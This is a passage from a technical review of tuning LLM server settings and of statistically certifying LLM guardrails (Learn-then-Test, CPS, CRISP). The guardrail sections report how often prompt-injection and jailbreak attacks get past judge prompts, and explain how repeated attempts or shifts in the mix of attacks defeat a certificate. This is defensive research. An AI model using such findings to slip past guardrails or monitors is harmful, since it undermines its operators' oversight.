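1. Try as many evenly spread configurations as there are settings.
2. Fit GPs to the performance measurements, and a separate model to the record of which configurations crashed.
3. Remove configurations that break a known rule.
4. Remove those whose predicted probability of running is below a threshold $\Delta$.
5. Test one or more of the remaining configurations, add the results and return to step 2.

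The version of vLLM used in most of the tests has three known rules. A step must allow at least as many tokens as there are requests in a batch, chunked prefill and prefix caching cannot both be on, and without chunked prefill a step must allow at least as many tokens as the model's maximum length. For a model with a maximum length of 4,096 tokens, these rules exclude about two thirds of the combinations of settings before any trial.

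The remaining crashes depend on the service. For some services, vLLM often timed out when the scheduling delay was large. SCOOT predicts such crashes with a random forest, a collection of decision trees that each make a prediction by applying a series of tests, such as whether the scheduling delay is above 1.2. It uses the average of these predictions as the probability that the configuration will run. Trees can represent an abrupt change at a threshold, and because the forest is separate, crashes don't distort the GPs.

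The threshold $\Delta$ starts at 0.5. It rises by 0.05 after a crash, up to 0.75, and falls by 0.05 after five configurations without a crash, down to 0.25. At that minimum, SCOOT may test a configuration with a predicted crash probability of 75%. A safe method with $\beta = 2$ would require an almost 98% probability of not crashing. SCOOT's lower threshold makes sense on a test machine, where a crash near a promising region does little harm and shows where the boundary is.

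Which performance measure SCOOT improves depends on the application. For a chatbot it reduces both delays together, using expected hypervolume improvement, an extension of expected improvement to several objectives. With the default configuration as the reference point, a single configuration scores

$$\max(0, \text{first-token time saved}) \times \max(0, \text{time per token saved})$$

so it gets nothing for improving one delay at the expense of the other. For several configurations, the method measures the total area that their rectangles cover, and looks for a trial likely to enlarge it. Cheng and colleagues chose this over a weighted sum because the time to first token can be thousands of times the time per token, which makes sensible weights hard to find.

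Each search had 30 trials of 5 to 10 minutes, so a full search took two and a half to five hours. Sending requests took 100 seconds of each trial. The requests came from logs of four Ant Group applications, and the models were Llama 2 with 7 or 13 billion parameters, running on two or four GPUs.

| Application | Measure | Largest improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | throughput | 68.3% higher |
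| Classification | 95th-percentile delay | 40.6% lower |
| Chatbot | time to first token; time per token | 98.9% lower; 10.5% lower |
| Database queries from text | time to first token; time per token | 99.8% lower; 61.0% lower |

These are the best cases among several machines and models. A 99% drop in the time to first token probably means that a long queue built up under the worse configuration at the test's request rate. The gain would be much smaller at a rate that both configurations could handle.

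A second test gives a better idea of typical gains. It covered two story-writing services with an 80-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs. SCOOT raised throughput by 28% to 37% over the default settings of vLLM and of TensorRT-LLM, NVIDIA's serving engine. The company's experts had gained at most 7%, mainly by switching on well-known features. The services also had limits on both delays. Cheng and colleagues enforced these limits by discarding configurations that broke them, so only the final choice had to comply.

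Learning to predict crashes greatly improved results for the chatbot, which crashed often, but made little difference for classification, which rarely crashed. The comparison with ordinary Bayesian optimisation provides only limited evidence about GPs, because that version also used a random forest for the objective.

The best configuration for one service sometimes performed poorly on another or crashed it. A configuration that ran safely on one service may therefore not be a safe starting point for the next, even if both use the same software.

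### SLO-Guard: a tie with random search

Lysenstøen's SLO-Guard, a student project from April 2026, also learns from crashes but doesn't use a GP. It tunes eight vLLM settings to maximise goodput, the number of tokens per second in answers that meet the delay limits. It first corrects any configuration that breaks a known rule. If the batch could need more cache than the formula for $K$ allows, it shortens the context length and then, if necessary, reduces the batch size. Requests seldom all reach the maximum length at once, so this cautious correction may rule out configurations that would have worked.

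SLO-Guard then searches in two phases. The first makes random changes to a configuration, large at the start and smaller later, until there are enough good and bad results. The second uses a tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE), which estimates how common each kind of configuration is among the good trials and among the bad ones, then picks a configuration much more typical of the good trials than the bad. This second phase treats a crash as an extreme violation of the limits. SLO-Guard also records whether the server failed to start, failed on its first short request or failed under load, since these failures have different causes.

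Lysenstøen compared it with random search on Qwen2-1.5B, a small model, using one A100 GPU. Each method had five runs of 15 trials, each run with a different random seed.

| Result | Random search | SLO-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Trials within all limits | 75 of 75 | 75 of 75 |
| Crashes | 0 | 0 |
| Best average delay per request | 470.5 ms | 465.7 ms |
| Trials in the fast region, out of 15 | 7.4 | 10.2 |
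| Share of trials in the fast region after first finding it | 54% | 88% |

The difference in best delay could easily be due to chance. SLO-Guard's advantage was returning to slow configurations less often. This has limited value on a test machine, where a slow trial does little more harm than a fast one and the operator keeps only the best configuration. It would matter far more on a live server, where users would have to wait during the slow trials.

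Random search did so well because a single switch, eager mode, accounted for over 95% of the variation in delay. Requests took about 2,100 milliseconds with eager mode on and 470 with it off. Random search turns it off half the time, so its expected number of fast trials is 7.5 out of 15, almost exactly what it achieved. Its chance of missing the fast region in all 15 trials is about one in 33,000. After a few fast trials, further search can improve the result only slightly.

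Lysenstøen's more general reason for choosing random search as the main baseline is that, with only 15 trials and mostly discrete settings, a more elaborate model usually has too little data to do better. The code also includes constrained Bayesian optimisation with a GP, but the paper reports no results for it, so the study doesn't show whether a GP would have helped.

The experiment also did not test SLO-Guard's handling of crashes, because nothing crashed. The correction step may have prevented crashes, but Lysenstøen did not run the search without it. The model was also small, about 3 GB on a 40 GB GPU, so memory was unlikely to run out.

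The check on the limits was also weak. One limit applied to the 99th-percentile time to first token, but each trial sent only five requests, all from the same template. A configuration that exceeded the limit on one request in ten would still pass such a trial 59% of the time.

### Giving the Gaussian process a head start

GPs can work well on server settings if researchers build in what they know. *ECO* (Zou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tuned servers that divide each layer of a model between two groups of GPUs, with the aim of using less energy. The settings included each group's size, clock speed and power cap. Delays could be at most 5% longer than with the default settings, and throughput at most 5% lower.

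Slowing one group saves power there but can leave the other group waiting, and waiting GPUs also use power. ECO therefore starts with a model of how work passes between the groups. This gives a predicted log energy $m_0(x)$ with uncertainty $s_0(x)$, and the GP only has to learn the error in that prediction:

$$\mu_E(x) = m_0(x) + s_0(x)\,\mu_h(x)$$

where $\mu_h(x)$ is the GP's estimate of the error, in units of $s_0(x)$. To pick a trial, ECO multiplies the expected energy saving by the probability of meeting the limits and by the probability that the configuration runs at all, then divides by the expected cost of the trial in GPU-hours. A failed trial counts towards the budget and updates the probability of running, but supplies no energy value to distort the GP.

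In the tests on A6000 GPUs, ECO had 16 trials to search a space of 2,700 to 22,950 valid configurations. The configurations it chose used 33.1% less energy on average than those chosen by constrained Bayesian optimisation without the built-in model. In one test, ECO reached an energy target after 4 trials, while ordinary constrained optimisation took 10 to reach the same target. On new requests in 16 scenarios, ECO's chosen configurations met the limits and used 40.5% less energy on average than the default.

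*BOute* tunes how requests are routed between a small and a large model, and it improves the GP by describing the settings differently. Difficulty scores often cluster, so a small change in a routing threshold can send many more requests to one model. BOute therefore tunes the share of requests each model receives, which affects delay more smoothly. With this and similar changes, a search over 24 GPUs of three types took 23.5 seconds instead of 3.6 minutes. The search is this fast because BOute looks up delays in a database built with a simulator.

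### InferOpt: checking the budget first

Some settings trade speed against answer quality. In *InferOpt*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tuned two kinds: the share of the KV cache to keep in each of 28 layers of Qwen2.5-7B, and the number of experts (specialised parts of a layer) that each token passes through in 26 layers of DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

The cost of such a configuration follows from simple arithmetic. For the cache it is the average share kept,

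$$\bar\rho = \frac{1}{28}\sum_{l=1}^{28}\rho_l$$

InferOpt calculates $\bar\rho$, a stand-in for memory use, before running the model and rejects any configuration above the current budget, so these rejections use no trials. It lowers the budget as the search finds acceptable configurations. Because $\bar\rho$ does not predict delays, a limit on delay would still require a measurement. The test with experts had no hard limit on cost.

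Each search ran 24 trials with a two-objective version of TPE. To save time, every trial in a search scored the model on the same small sample of questions, 210 for the cache and 384 for the experts. Chen and colleagues then tested the chosen configurations on other questions, 1,050 for the cache and 768 for the experts.

For the experts, the rankings of configurations on the sample and on the new questions had a correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement. Ignoring ties, the two rankings agreed on which of two configurations was better about four times out of five, which is good enough only for making a shortlist.

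Cache compression reduced quality much more on new questions than on the sample used during the search. On the sample, the configuration that kept the least of the cache, 27%, lost only 0.05 points of quality. On the new questions, configurations that kept 32% lost at least 5.8 points from the full-cache score of 43.8. The two tests may differ in other ways, but an operator who relied on the sample alone could have deployed a much worse model than expected. InferOpt's distribution across layers still scored 3.2 to 6.1 points higher than keeping the same average share in every layer. It also cut the time per token for long prompts from 19.1 milliseconds without compression to about 10.

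### AIConfigurator: predicting without trials

AIConfigurator estimates both delays without testing each configuration. It adds up measured times for a model's basic operations, such as multiplying matrices or passing data between GPUs, to estimate how long each step of prefill and decoding will take, and calculates the delays from those estimates. NVIDIA's engineers measure the operations once for each combination of hardware and serving software, which takes about 30 GPU-hours. For one large model, the tool evaluated 506 configurations in 0.84 seconds, whereas testing them all would have taken 99.5 hours.

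Like Facebook's simulator, the tool is better at ranking configurations than at showing that one meets a limit. Its average error in predicting the time per token was 8% overall and 12% for vLLM. For the time to first token, the average error was between 17% and 22%, depending on the model and the serving software. If the limit is 500 milliseconds and the tool predicts 450, an error of that size could mean the real time is about 540.

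Xu and colleagues also left out cases where the first token took more than a second, because they attributed these to abnormal queues. But long queues are what a delay limit is meant to prevent. The tool models an average request under steady load, so it does not directly predict how long the slowest 1% of requests will take.

In the paper's example of a server with eight GPUs, AIConfigurator recommended running prefill and decoding on separate GPUs. This doubled throughput over the best configuration that ran them together, from 321.5 to 648.3 tokens per second per GPU, and met both delay limits. When the researchers tested the recommended configurations on real hardware, the throughput predictions were off by up to 17.4%. Testing the few best candidates this way would reveal such errors before a new configuration serves any users.

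### Test copies instead of safe exploration

None of these systems tried its configurations on live users.

| System | Trials per search | Where they ran |
|---|---|---|
| SCOOT | 30 | the same type and number of GPUs as the service, with logged requests |
| SLO-Guard | 15 | a rented GPU, with artificial requests |
| ECO | 16 | test GPUs, with request times and lengths from a Microsoft Azure log |
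| InferOpt | 24 | one GPU, with benchmark questions |
| BOute | no live trials | a database of simulated delays and a sample of queries |
| AIConfigurator | none | calculation from measured operations |

Copying a language-model server is easier than copying a database because the copy needs only the model's weights and a log of requests, not the customer's stored data. Thirty ten-minute trials on eight GPUs use 40 GPU-hours. SCOOT can run these trials on GPUs that are idle at night or at weekends. Testing two configurations at a time nearly halved the tuning time without making the result worse.

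Crashes and delays on such a copy harm nobody, so the search needs no initial safe set, no bound on the RKHS norm and no Lipschitz constant. It can also reach settings beyond an unsafe region that SafeOpt could not cross. For these two kinds of limit, constrained optimisation on a copy is usually the better choice if the operator can afford the hardware.

The results apply to real use only as far as the test resembles it. The first version of Lysenstøen's test sent each request only after the previous one had finished, so the server never handled two at once. Correcting this raised the best delay found by random search from 431 to 470 milliseconds and revealed differences between runs. Cheng and colleagues found that the order in which requests arrived hardly affected which configuration was best, but did affect its delays.

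Short tests also miss infrequent failures. If a configuration crashes once a day on average, a 100-second test has about a 0.1% chance of catching a crash. Configurations chosen to save as much as possible may leave little room for a change in demand. Two of the configurations ECO chose had throughput less than 1% above the limit.

It therefore makes sense to leave a margin when choosing the configuration, run it on the copy for much longer than a normal trial, then move live traffic over gradually while keeping the old configuration ready. The first live users still face some risk, but from one well-tested configuration instead of 30 untested ones.

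Safe exploration remains useful when a service is too large to duplicate, or when a limit depends on how people react, which replayed requests cannot show. The second case matters little for SCOOT, because Cheng and colleagues left out settings that could change the model's output, such as compressing its weights. InferOpt's settings do change the answers, so tests on a copy of the service would miss the harm those settings could do if the tests measured only speed and crashes.

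## Language-model guardrails: searching and certifying

A guardrail is a prompt, filter or classifier that blocks unsafe inputs or outputs of a language model. To tune one, an operator has to measure the share of attacks it misses and the share of harmless requests it lets through.

### Forty-eight combinations of prompts and filters

*Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models* (Abdulkadir, 2025) treated guardrail design as an ordinary tuning problem. The study used Mistral-7B, a small open model, with four optional safety instructions and a filter. Two of the instructions concern jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model break its rules, and two concern requests for malicious software. The filter is a classifier that reads a request together with its answer and estimates the probability that the exchange is harmful. If the estimate reaches a cutoff, the user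 gets a standard refusal instead of the answer. Each instruction could be on or off, and the filter could be off or use a cutoff of 0.5 or 0.8, which gives 48 configurations.

Abdulkadir first tested all 48 configurations on 50 malware requests, 50 jailbreaks and 50 harmless requests, and used the same classifier to count the harmful answers. The table shows five of them.

| Safety instructions | Filter cutoff | Malware requests: harmful answers | Jailbreaks: harmful answers | Harmless requests: answers flagged |
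|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | off | 48% | 98% | 42% |
| none | 0.5 | 44% | 90% | 22% |
| none | 0.8 | 38% | 90% | 32% |
| all four | 0.5 | 40% | 90% | 22% |
| both on jailbreaks, one on malware | 0.5 | 42% | 90% | 16% |

These numbers are hard to interpret. With the cutoff at 0.5, the filter substituted a refusal for every answer that the classifier rated at least 50% likely to be harmful, yet the classifier still counted 90% of the jailbreaks as successful. If the study used the same cutoff for counting, all of those successes were refusals, presumably flagged because the classifier's input also includes the request. No column measures helpfulness either. Abdulkadir uses the last column as a stand-in for excessive refusals, but the classifier is unlikely to flag a polite refusal of a harmless question, so a model that refused everything could score well.

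Abdulkadir then used Optuna, an open-source tuning library, to search the same configurations for the lowest value of

$$0.4\,(\text{malware}) + 0.4\,(\text{jailbreaks}) + 0.1\,(\text{harmless flagged}) + 0.1\,(\text{delay})$$

with all four terms normalised. Optuna ran 24 trials with only 10 requests of each kind, and Abdulkadir re-scored the best five configurations on the full sets. The winner matched or slightly beat the best of the full grid.

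The paper reports that Optuna needed roughly a tenth of the evaluations and an eighth of the time that the grid search did. The grid took 7,200 requests and Optuna's 24 trials took 720, but re-scoring the five finalists took another 750, so Optuna used about a fifth as many requests in total. The paper reports no comparison with random search. Because 24 trials cover up to half of the configurations, picking 24 at random would include at least one of the five best 98% of the time.

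A weighted sum also lets a faster answer make up for a more harmful one. Abdulkadir suggests that a real deployment would use several objectives or constraints instead. But 50 requests are too few to check a constraint. If 20 of 50 answers are harmful, the true rate could be from 26% to 55%. Even a configuration with no harmful answers in 50 could have a true rate of almost 6%.

### Why the best result is usually lucky

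Small samples cause more trouble when an engineer picks the best of many results, as in Facebook's noisy tests. Suppose 20 guardrail prompts all miss 12% of attacks, the limit is 10%, and the engineer tests each prompt on its own sample of 100 attacks. Each prompt has a one-in-three chance of appearing to meet the limit, so at least one of the 20 almost certainly will. In more than half of such searches, the engineer would deploy a prompt that missed 6 attacks or fewer in testing, at most half its true rate.

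The winner therefore needs a second test on new examples, and the engineer needs a rule for how good the result has to be.

### Learn-then-Test

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) supplies such a rule. The operator chooses a limit $\alpha$ on the true failure rate and an acceptable probability $\delta$ of wrongly certifying a configuration. The method also needs calibration data, which are labelled examples not used in the search.

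1. Fix a list of $N$ candidate configurations before looking at the calibration data.
2. For each candidate, start from the null hypothesis that it is unsafe, meaning that its true failure rate is above $\alpha$.
3. Run the candidate on the $n$ calibration examples and count its failures, $k$. The p-value is the chance of $k$ or fewer failures if the true rate were exactly $\alpha$:

$$p = \sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i}\,\alpha^i (1-\alpha)^{n-i}$$

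4. Certify the candidate if $p \le \delta/N$.
5. Deploy any certified candidate. If there is none, deploy none of them.

Dividing $\delta$ by $N$ is the Bonferroni correction. Each unsafe candidate passes with probability at most $\delta/N$, so even if all $N$ are unsafe, the chance that any of them passes is at most $\delta$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every certified candidate therefore meets the limit. In step 5, the operator can choose any certified candidate, such as the one that blocks the fewest harmless requests, and can measure this on the same calibration data without weakening the guarantee.

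In the example with 20 prompts and $\delta = 0.05$, a prompt passes only if its p-value is at most 0.0025. A prompt that misses 2 of 100 attacks passes, with a p-value of 0.0019, but one that misses 3 fails, with 0.0078. If all 20 prompts have a true miss rate of 12%, the chance that any of them passes is 0.6%. The test is this strict mainly because the sample is small. With 500 attacks, a prompt could miss up to 31, or 6.2%, and still pass.

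The formula above suits results that are either a success or a failure. For graded losses between 0 and 1, such as the share of an answer that is wrong, one can use a p-value from Hoeffding's inequality,

$$p = e^{-2n(\alpha - \hat r)^2}$$

where $\hat r$ is the measured average loss and is below $\alpha$. This is much less sensitive. For 2 misses in 100 it gives 0.28 instead of 0.0019. Angelopoulos and colleagues use a tighter combination of two inequalities.

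The guarantee requires only that the calibration examples are independent draws from the same source as future data. It doesn't need a kernel, RKHS norm or Lipschitz constant. But it covers only the final configuration chosen, whereas SafeOpt's guarantee covers every trial.

The monograph *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees* (Farzaneh and Simeone, June 2026) compared 12 configurations of an image classifier with an error limit of 20% and $\delta = 0.2$. Over 100 random splits of the data, the configuration with the lowest measured error broke the limit in 53% of runs, compared with 3% for the one chosen by Learn-then-Test.

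In this experiment, both methods picked the configuration with the lowest measured error, Learn-then-Test from the certified ones and the other method from all 12. Given the same data, they make the same choice whenever Learn-then-Test certifies anything, because the configuration with the lowest measured error also has the lowest p-value. Learn-then-Test therefore did not find better configurations. Its safety improvement must come from the runs in which it certified nothing and so made no choice, which would be at least half of them.

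### How many examples a certificate takes

The smallest possible sample is one with no failures at all. A configuration with a true failure rate of $\alpha$ has a chance of $(1-\alpha)^n$ of getting through $n$ examples without one. To certify a single configuration, this chance must be at most $\delta$, so

$$n \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

For a limit of 1% at 95% confidence, this is 298.1, which rounds up to 299 examples. With 20 configurations and a Bonferroni correction, $\delta$ becomes 0.0025, and each configuration needs 597 examples.

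| Limit on the failure rate | Examples for one configuration | Examples for each of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 57 |
| 1% | 299 | 597 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,989 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 59,912 |

All 20 configurations can share the same 597 examples, because the Bonferroni correction does not require independent tests. The operator then labels 597 examples but runs the model 11,940 times.

The required sample size grows slowly with the number of candidates, from 597 examples for 20 candidates to 986 for 1,000. Tightening the limit has a much larger effect, since each tenfold reduction requires about ten times as many examples.

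These are minimum sizes, and a good configuration will often fail the test. One with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 examples without a failure. Allowing one failure requires 473 examples, and allowing two requires 628. It makes sense to estimate the candidates' likely failure rate first, then collect enough examples that a candidate with that rate will probably pass.

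### Choosing which configurations to test

The Bonferroni correction gives every candidate the same share of $\delta$, even those with little chance of passing. In fixed-sequence testing, the operator instead ranks the candidates from most to least likely to be safe, without looking at the calibration data. They then test each in turn at the full level $\delta$ and stop at the first failure. An unsafe candidate can be certified only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes, which happens with probability at most $\delta$.

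Filter thresholds have a natural order, from strictest to loosest. When 20 thresholds are tested in that order against a 1% limit, each needs 299 examples without a failure instead of 597. However, one unlucky result near the start can end the procedure before it reaches more useful settings. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore also describe a version with several starting points, which share $\delta$ between them.

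Prompts and combinations of several settings have no such order, and there may be too many of them to test. *Risk-Controlling Model Selection via Guided Bayesian Optimization* (Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) uses Bayesian optimisation to shortlist candidates and order them. It splits the labelled data into a validation set for the search and a calibration set for the final tests.

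The search aims for configurations that will only just pass. Those with a much lower failure rate are usually worse on the other objective, for example because they block too many harmless requests. Under Hoeffding's inequality, a configuration passes on $m$ calibration examples if its measured failure rate is at most

$$\alpha_{\max} = \alpha - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}$$

For a limit of 5%, $\delta = 0.1$ and 5,000 examples, $\alpha_{\max}$ is 3.5%, whereas an exact binomial test would allow about 4.6%. Because the validation set is also finite, the search targets a range around $\alpha_{\max}$. With 5,000 validation examples and the paper's settings, the formula gives a range of 0.4% to 6.5%. In practice, the researchers use a tighter inequality, which narrows this range.

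The rest of the method combines familiar parts:

1. Fit a GP to each objective on the validation data.
2. Try the configuration whose predicted results would add the most area within the target range. This is a local form of the hypervolume improvement that SCOOT used for its two delays.
3. When the budget runs out, drop every configuration that another one beats on all objectives.
4. Rank the rest by their p-values on the validation data.
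5. Run a fixed-sequence test on the calibration data, and choose the best configuration that passes.

If the GP is bad, the candidates may be poor and perhaps none will pass the final test, but the chance of certifying an unsafe one is still at most $\delta$, because that test doesn't use the GP. LoSBO protected its safe set from GP errors in a similar way, but it required a known Lipschitz constant.

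Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues tested budgets of 10 to 50 configurations. In one comparison, 50 configurations matched a uniform grid of more than 6,000. The method outperformed the alternatives in almost all tests, which covered fairness, robustness to misleading features, image generation and the pruning of a text classifier. None of the tests involved a guardrail, but an operator could use the same procedure for filter thresholds and routing scores.

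### Testing as labels arrive

A p-value of this kind is valid only if the operator fixes the number of examples in advance. An operator who checks after every new example and stops at the first good result is more likely to get that result by chance. In a live service, though, labels often arrive gradually as reviewers work through conversations, and waiting for the full sample wastes time when the answer is already clear.

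An e-value allows repeated checks. It is a number that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the configuration is unsafe, so a large value is evidence of safety. Farzaneh and Simeone mention that one can think of it as a betting score. Imagine a gambler who starts with 1 unit and bets on each example that the guardrail will catch the attack. After $n$ attacks the gambler has

$$W_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \big(1 + b\,(\alpha - m_i)\big)$$

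where $m_i$ is 1 if the guardrail missed attack $i$ and 0 if it caught it, and $b$ sets the size of the bets. If the true rate of misses is above $\alpha$, each factor averages less than 1 and the gambler tends to lose money. The chance that $W_n$ ever reaches $1/\delta$ is then at most $\delta$, however often one looks.

For a limit of 1% and $\delta = 0.05$, the gambler's winnings have to reach 20. If $b$ is 0.505, each miss halves the winnings and each catch raises them by about 0.5%. Reaching 20 then takes 595 attacks if there are no misses, and each miss adds about 138 more. A test of fixed size needs only 299 attacks without a miss, but it fails at the first miss, while the gambler can carry on. With the largest bets allowed, the gambler would also need only 299 attacks without a miss, but a single miss would reduce the winnings to zero.

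Adaptive Learn-then-Test, which Zecchin and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses this to test many candidates at once. With 20 candidates, the simplest correction for multiple testing requires the evidence for each to reach 400 instead of 20. The method works in rounds, giving most new evaluations to the candidates with the strongest evidence of safety so far and the rest to candidates picked at random. According to Farzaneh and Simeone, it identifies safe configurations with substantially fewer evaluations than testing every candidate on the full data, and the guarantee holds whenever the operator decides to stop. In principle, a GP could choose the next candidate, because the bets stay valid under any selection rule that uses only past results.

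The monograph also covers methods that get most of their labels from another model. These labels cost less than human labels but are biased, so the methods use a smaller set of human labels to estimate and correct the bias. One of them, R-AutoEval+, adjusts how much it relies on the model's labels as it gathers evidence about their quality.

### CPS: certifying a fixed pool of prompts

*Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) applies these ideas to guardrails that consist of a general-purpose language model and a system prompt. The model, called the judge, reads a message and replies with a single word to block or allow it. Many hosted models don't return a score that an operator could compare with a threshold, so the prompt is the main thing left to tune.

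The first of their two methods, CPS, generates candidate prompts and then applies Learn-then-Test to them. It runs an existing prompt optimiser on 20 random samples of the training data to produce 20 prompts, then tests them all on separate calibration data with a Bonferroni correction. From the prompts that pass, it picks the one that blocks the fewest harmless messages.

CPS can certify prompts more often when it has more calibration data. The researchers set $\delta$ to 0.10, so each of the 20 prompts has to pass at a level of 0.005. On their largest dataset, with 903 calibration attacks, a prompt can miss up to 67 attacks (7.4%) and still pass when the limit on the miss rate is 10%. On a dataset with 149 attacks, it can miss only 5 (3.4%).

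The theorem also gives a weak guarantee of usefulness, which is that the chosen prompt's pass rate for harmless messages is close to the best among the certified prompts. On the largest dataset, the gap is at most about 12 percentage points, if the operator accepts a further 10% chance that this guarantee fails.

### CRISP: using calibration data to guide the search

CPS cannot help if none of the 20 prompts is good enough. The second method, CRISP, writes new prompts in response to the results. In each of up to 20 rounds, it asks a language model for two rewrites. One starts from the most useful certified prompt and is meant to block fewer harmless messages. The other starts from the uncertified prompt that misses the fewest attacks and is meant to catch more. Each request includes a few examples of the prompt's mistakes, taken only from the training data.

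This creates a problem that Learn-then-Test avoids by fixing its list of candidates beforehand. If the search sees how each prompt did on the calibration data, it can gradually adapt to the quirks of those examples, and a later prompt may pass because of them. CRISP therefore uses a reusable holdout, a procedure that lets a search ask questions about a dataset while revealing very little of it. For each new prompt, it works as follows:

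1. Calculate an upper bound on the missed-attack rate from the training data. If it is above the limit, reject the prompt without consulting the calibration data.
2. Otherwise, calculate the same kind of bound from the calibration data. If the training bound is the more cautious of the two, report the training bound. The search then learns only that the prompt passed this check.
3. If the training bound is less cautious, report a rounded estimate from the calibration data with a margin added, and charge this against a budget. When the budget runs out, the search stops.

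Each answer reveals so little that the search could have gone only a limited number of ways. The correction covers all of them, much as a Bonferroni correction covers a fixed list, so the guarantee holds even though earlier answers influence later prompts.

The correction gets stricter with every check, which makes step 1 hard to pass on small datasets. The dataset with 149 calibration attacks has only 58 training attacks. At a limit of 10%, even a prompt that catches all 58 would fail step 1 after about four checks. CRISP never uses the harmless calibration messages during the search, so the final choice among certified prompts can use them as fresh data.

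### Missed attacks and harmless messages

Both methods were tested on prompt injection, in which text in a message is meant to override a model's instructions. The larger dataset, BIPIA, contains attacks hidden in documents, and Deepset contains direct attempts by users. Each cell gives the share of attacks missed and the share of harmless messages let through, measured on separate test data.

| Judge | Dataset | Limit | CPS | CRISP |
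|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | BIPIA | 10% | 6%, 84% | 2%, 58% |
| | | 20% | 12%, 86% | 11%, 86% |
| | | 30% | 25%, 88% | 20%, 86% |
| | Deepset | 10% | none certified | 2%, 83% |
| | | 20% | 5%, 97% | 13%, 95% |
| | | 30% | 16%, 96% | 11%, 96% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | BIPIA | 10% | none certified | 1%, 78% |
| | | 20% | none certified | 14%, 85% |
| | | 30% | 17%, 86% | 18%, 89% |
| | Deepset | 10% | none certified | 4%, 94% |
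| | | 20% | 9%, 99% | 5%, 99% |
| | | 30% | 15%, 100% | 9%, 100% |

Every certified prompt stayed within its limit. CRISP found a certified prompt in all 12 settings and CPS in 8, but CRISP's prompts weren't always better. With GPT-4o mini and a 10% limit on BIPIA, CRISP's prompt blocked 42% of harmless messages, while the CPS prompt blocked 16%.

The simple prompt that every search started from missed 60% of the BIPIA attacks with GPT-4o mini. Three ordinary prompt optimisers, which aim for the best average accuracy, reduced this to 19–37%. PIGuard, a classifier trained for this task, missed 15% and let through 86% of harmless messages, about the same as the certified prompts at the 20% limit. An operator could certify PIGuard on the same calibration data, without correcting for multiple tests because it is a single fixed classifier.

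The researchers also tested guardrails for a model's output, with GPT-5.4 mini as the judge and a 30% limit on the miss rate. The CPS prompt missed 21% of answers that revealed a confidential system prompt and let through 78% of harmless answers, while the CRISP prompt missed 8% and let through 60%. For answers that disclosed personal information, CPS missed 15% and let through 97% of harmless answers, while CRISP missed 22% and let through 96%. The three ordinary optimisers also stayed below the limit on both tasks, so certification added assurance but did not clearly improve the prompts.

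A single test set can't confirm a certificate, and some of these test sets were small. Deepset's has 55 attacks, so a missed-attack rate of 2% means one miss. Jawad and colleagues therefore repeated the CRISP search on 50 random splits of BIPIA with GPT-4o mini. With a 20% limit on missed attacks, the search certified a prompt in 49 splits, and all 49 prompts met the limit on the test data. With a 30% limit, it certified a prompt in all 50 splits, and all 50 met the limit. Under the theorem, a certified prompt is guaranteed only a 90% chance of meeting the limit. The average missed-attack rates were 9% and 15%, about half of what the limits allowed. The guarantee is evidently conservative, and partly for that reason the certified prompts block more harmless messages than the limits require.

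The search needs few trials. In one run with a 20% limit, the first rewrite produced a certified prompt that let through only 50% of harmless messages. After ten rounds, the chosen prompt let through 83%, and another 30 rounds didn't change which prompt was chosen. But each trial takes many model calls. For CPS, judging 20 prompts on BIPIA's 1,800 calibration messages takes 36,000 calls.

### What a certificate covers

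A certificate limits the rate of missed attacks, so a guardrail certified at 10% can still miss one attack in ten. Limits of 10% to 30% are far too lax for attacks that could do serious damage, and certifying a stricter limit takes more data. With 903 calibration attacks and 20 prompts, the lowest limit that CPS could certify is 0.6%, and only for a prompt that missed none of the attacks.

The rate is also an average over the attacks in the calibration data. Suppose that 5% of those attacks are of one type, and that a prompt misses all of these but only 3% of the others. Its overall miss rate is 7.9%, which is within a limit of 10%. If that type later makes up half of all attacks, the prompt will miss 51.5% of them, although neither the prompt nor the judge has changed. Similarly, a guardrail that blocks few harmless messages on average can still often block harmless questions from a particular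 group of users.

Attackers can cause such a shift on purpose, because they see which attempts fail and can try again. The certificate covers only one attempt per attack. If a guardrail missed 2% of attempts independently of each other, someone with 100 attempts would get through 87% of the time. Jawad and colleagues tested repeated attempts on 30 BIPIA attacks, with up to 100 versions of each. At most 7% of the attacks had a version that got past the CRISP prompt certified at 10%, compared with 80% for the prompt from one ordinary optimiser. The result is encouraging, but the sample is small, and the CRISP prompt with matching settings in the main test blocked 42% of harmless messages. The researchers treat the repeated-attempt test as a diagnostic, not as part of the guarantee.

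New uses also change the data, so a certificate based on chat messages doesn't apply to an agent that sends emails or queries a database. Kachuee, Htut and colleagues (2026) built guardrails for such agents in *MAS-Guard* and tuned the prompts with an automated loop that checked each revision on separate development data. Across six benchmarks and three agent models, the whole system reduced successful attacks by 71.5% to 86.3%. These are averages measured on known benchmarks, so they don't certify that the remaining rate of successful attacks is below any limit.

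A certificate also depends on who or what labels the examples. *C-SafeGen* (2026) certifies sets of generation settings whose risk, as measured by a guardrail model, stays below a chosen threshold. The certificate therefore limits how often this model would flag an answer, and doesn't cover harmful answers that the model misses. Abdulkadir's study had the same weakness, because it used the same classifier as both filter and judge.

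In *Conformal Calibration*, a review of these methods for wireless networks, Simeone, Park and Zecchin (2025) treat certification before deployment as only the first stage. They recommend then monitoring the running system's failures and adjusting its settings whenever conditions change, so that the average failure rate stays near its target over time. The online conformal rule for safe optimisation works this way, but it needs feedback on failures after they happen, and a missed attack may never be noticed.

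When the judge model changes, such as after a provider update, the operator needs a new certificate. With CPS, the operator can test the whole original pool again on the old calibration data with the full correction, because the pool never depended on that data. Testing only the current prompt would not be enough, because the operator chose it partly for its results on those examples. If the attacks have changed, the old examples no longer represent them, and the operator has to collect and label new ones.

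## A deployed assistant: rare harms and changing behaviour

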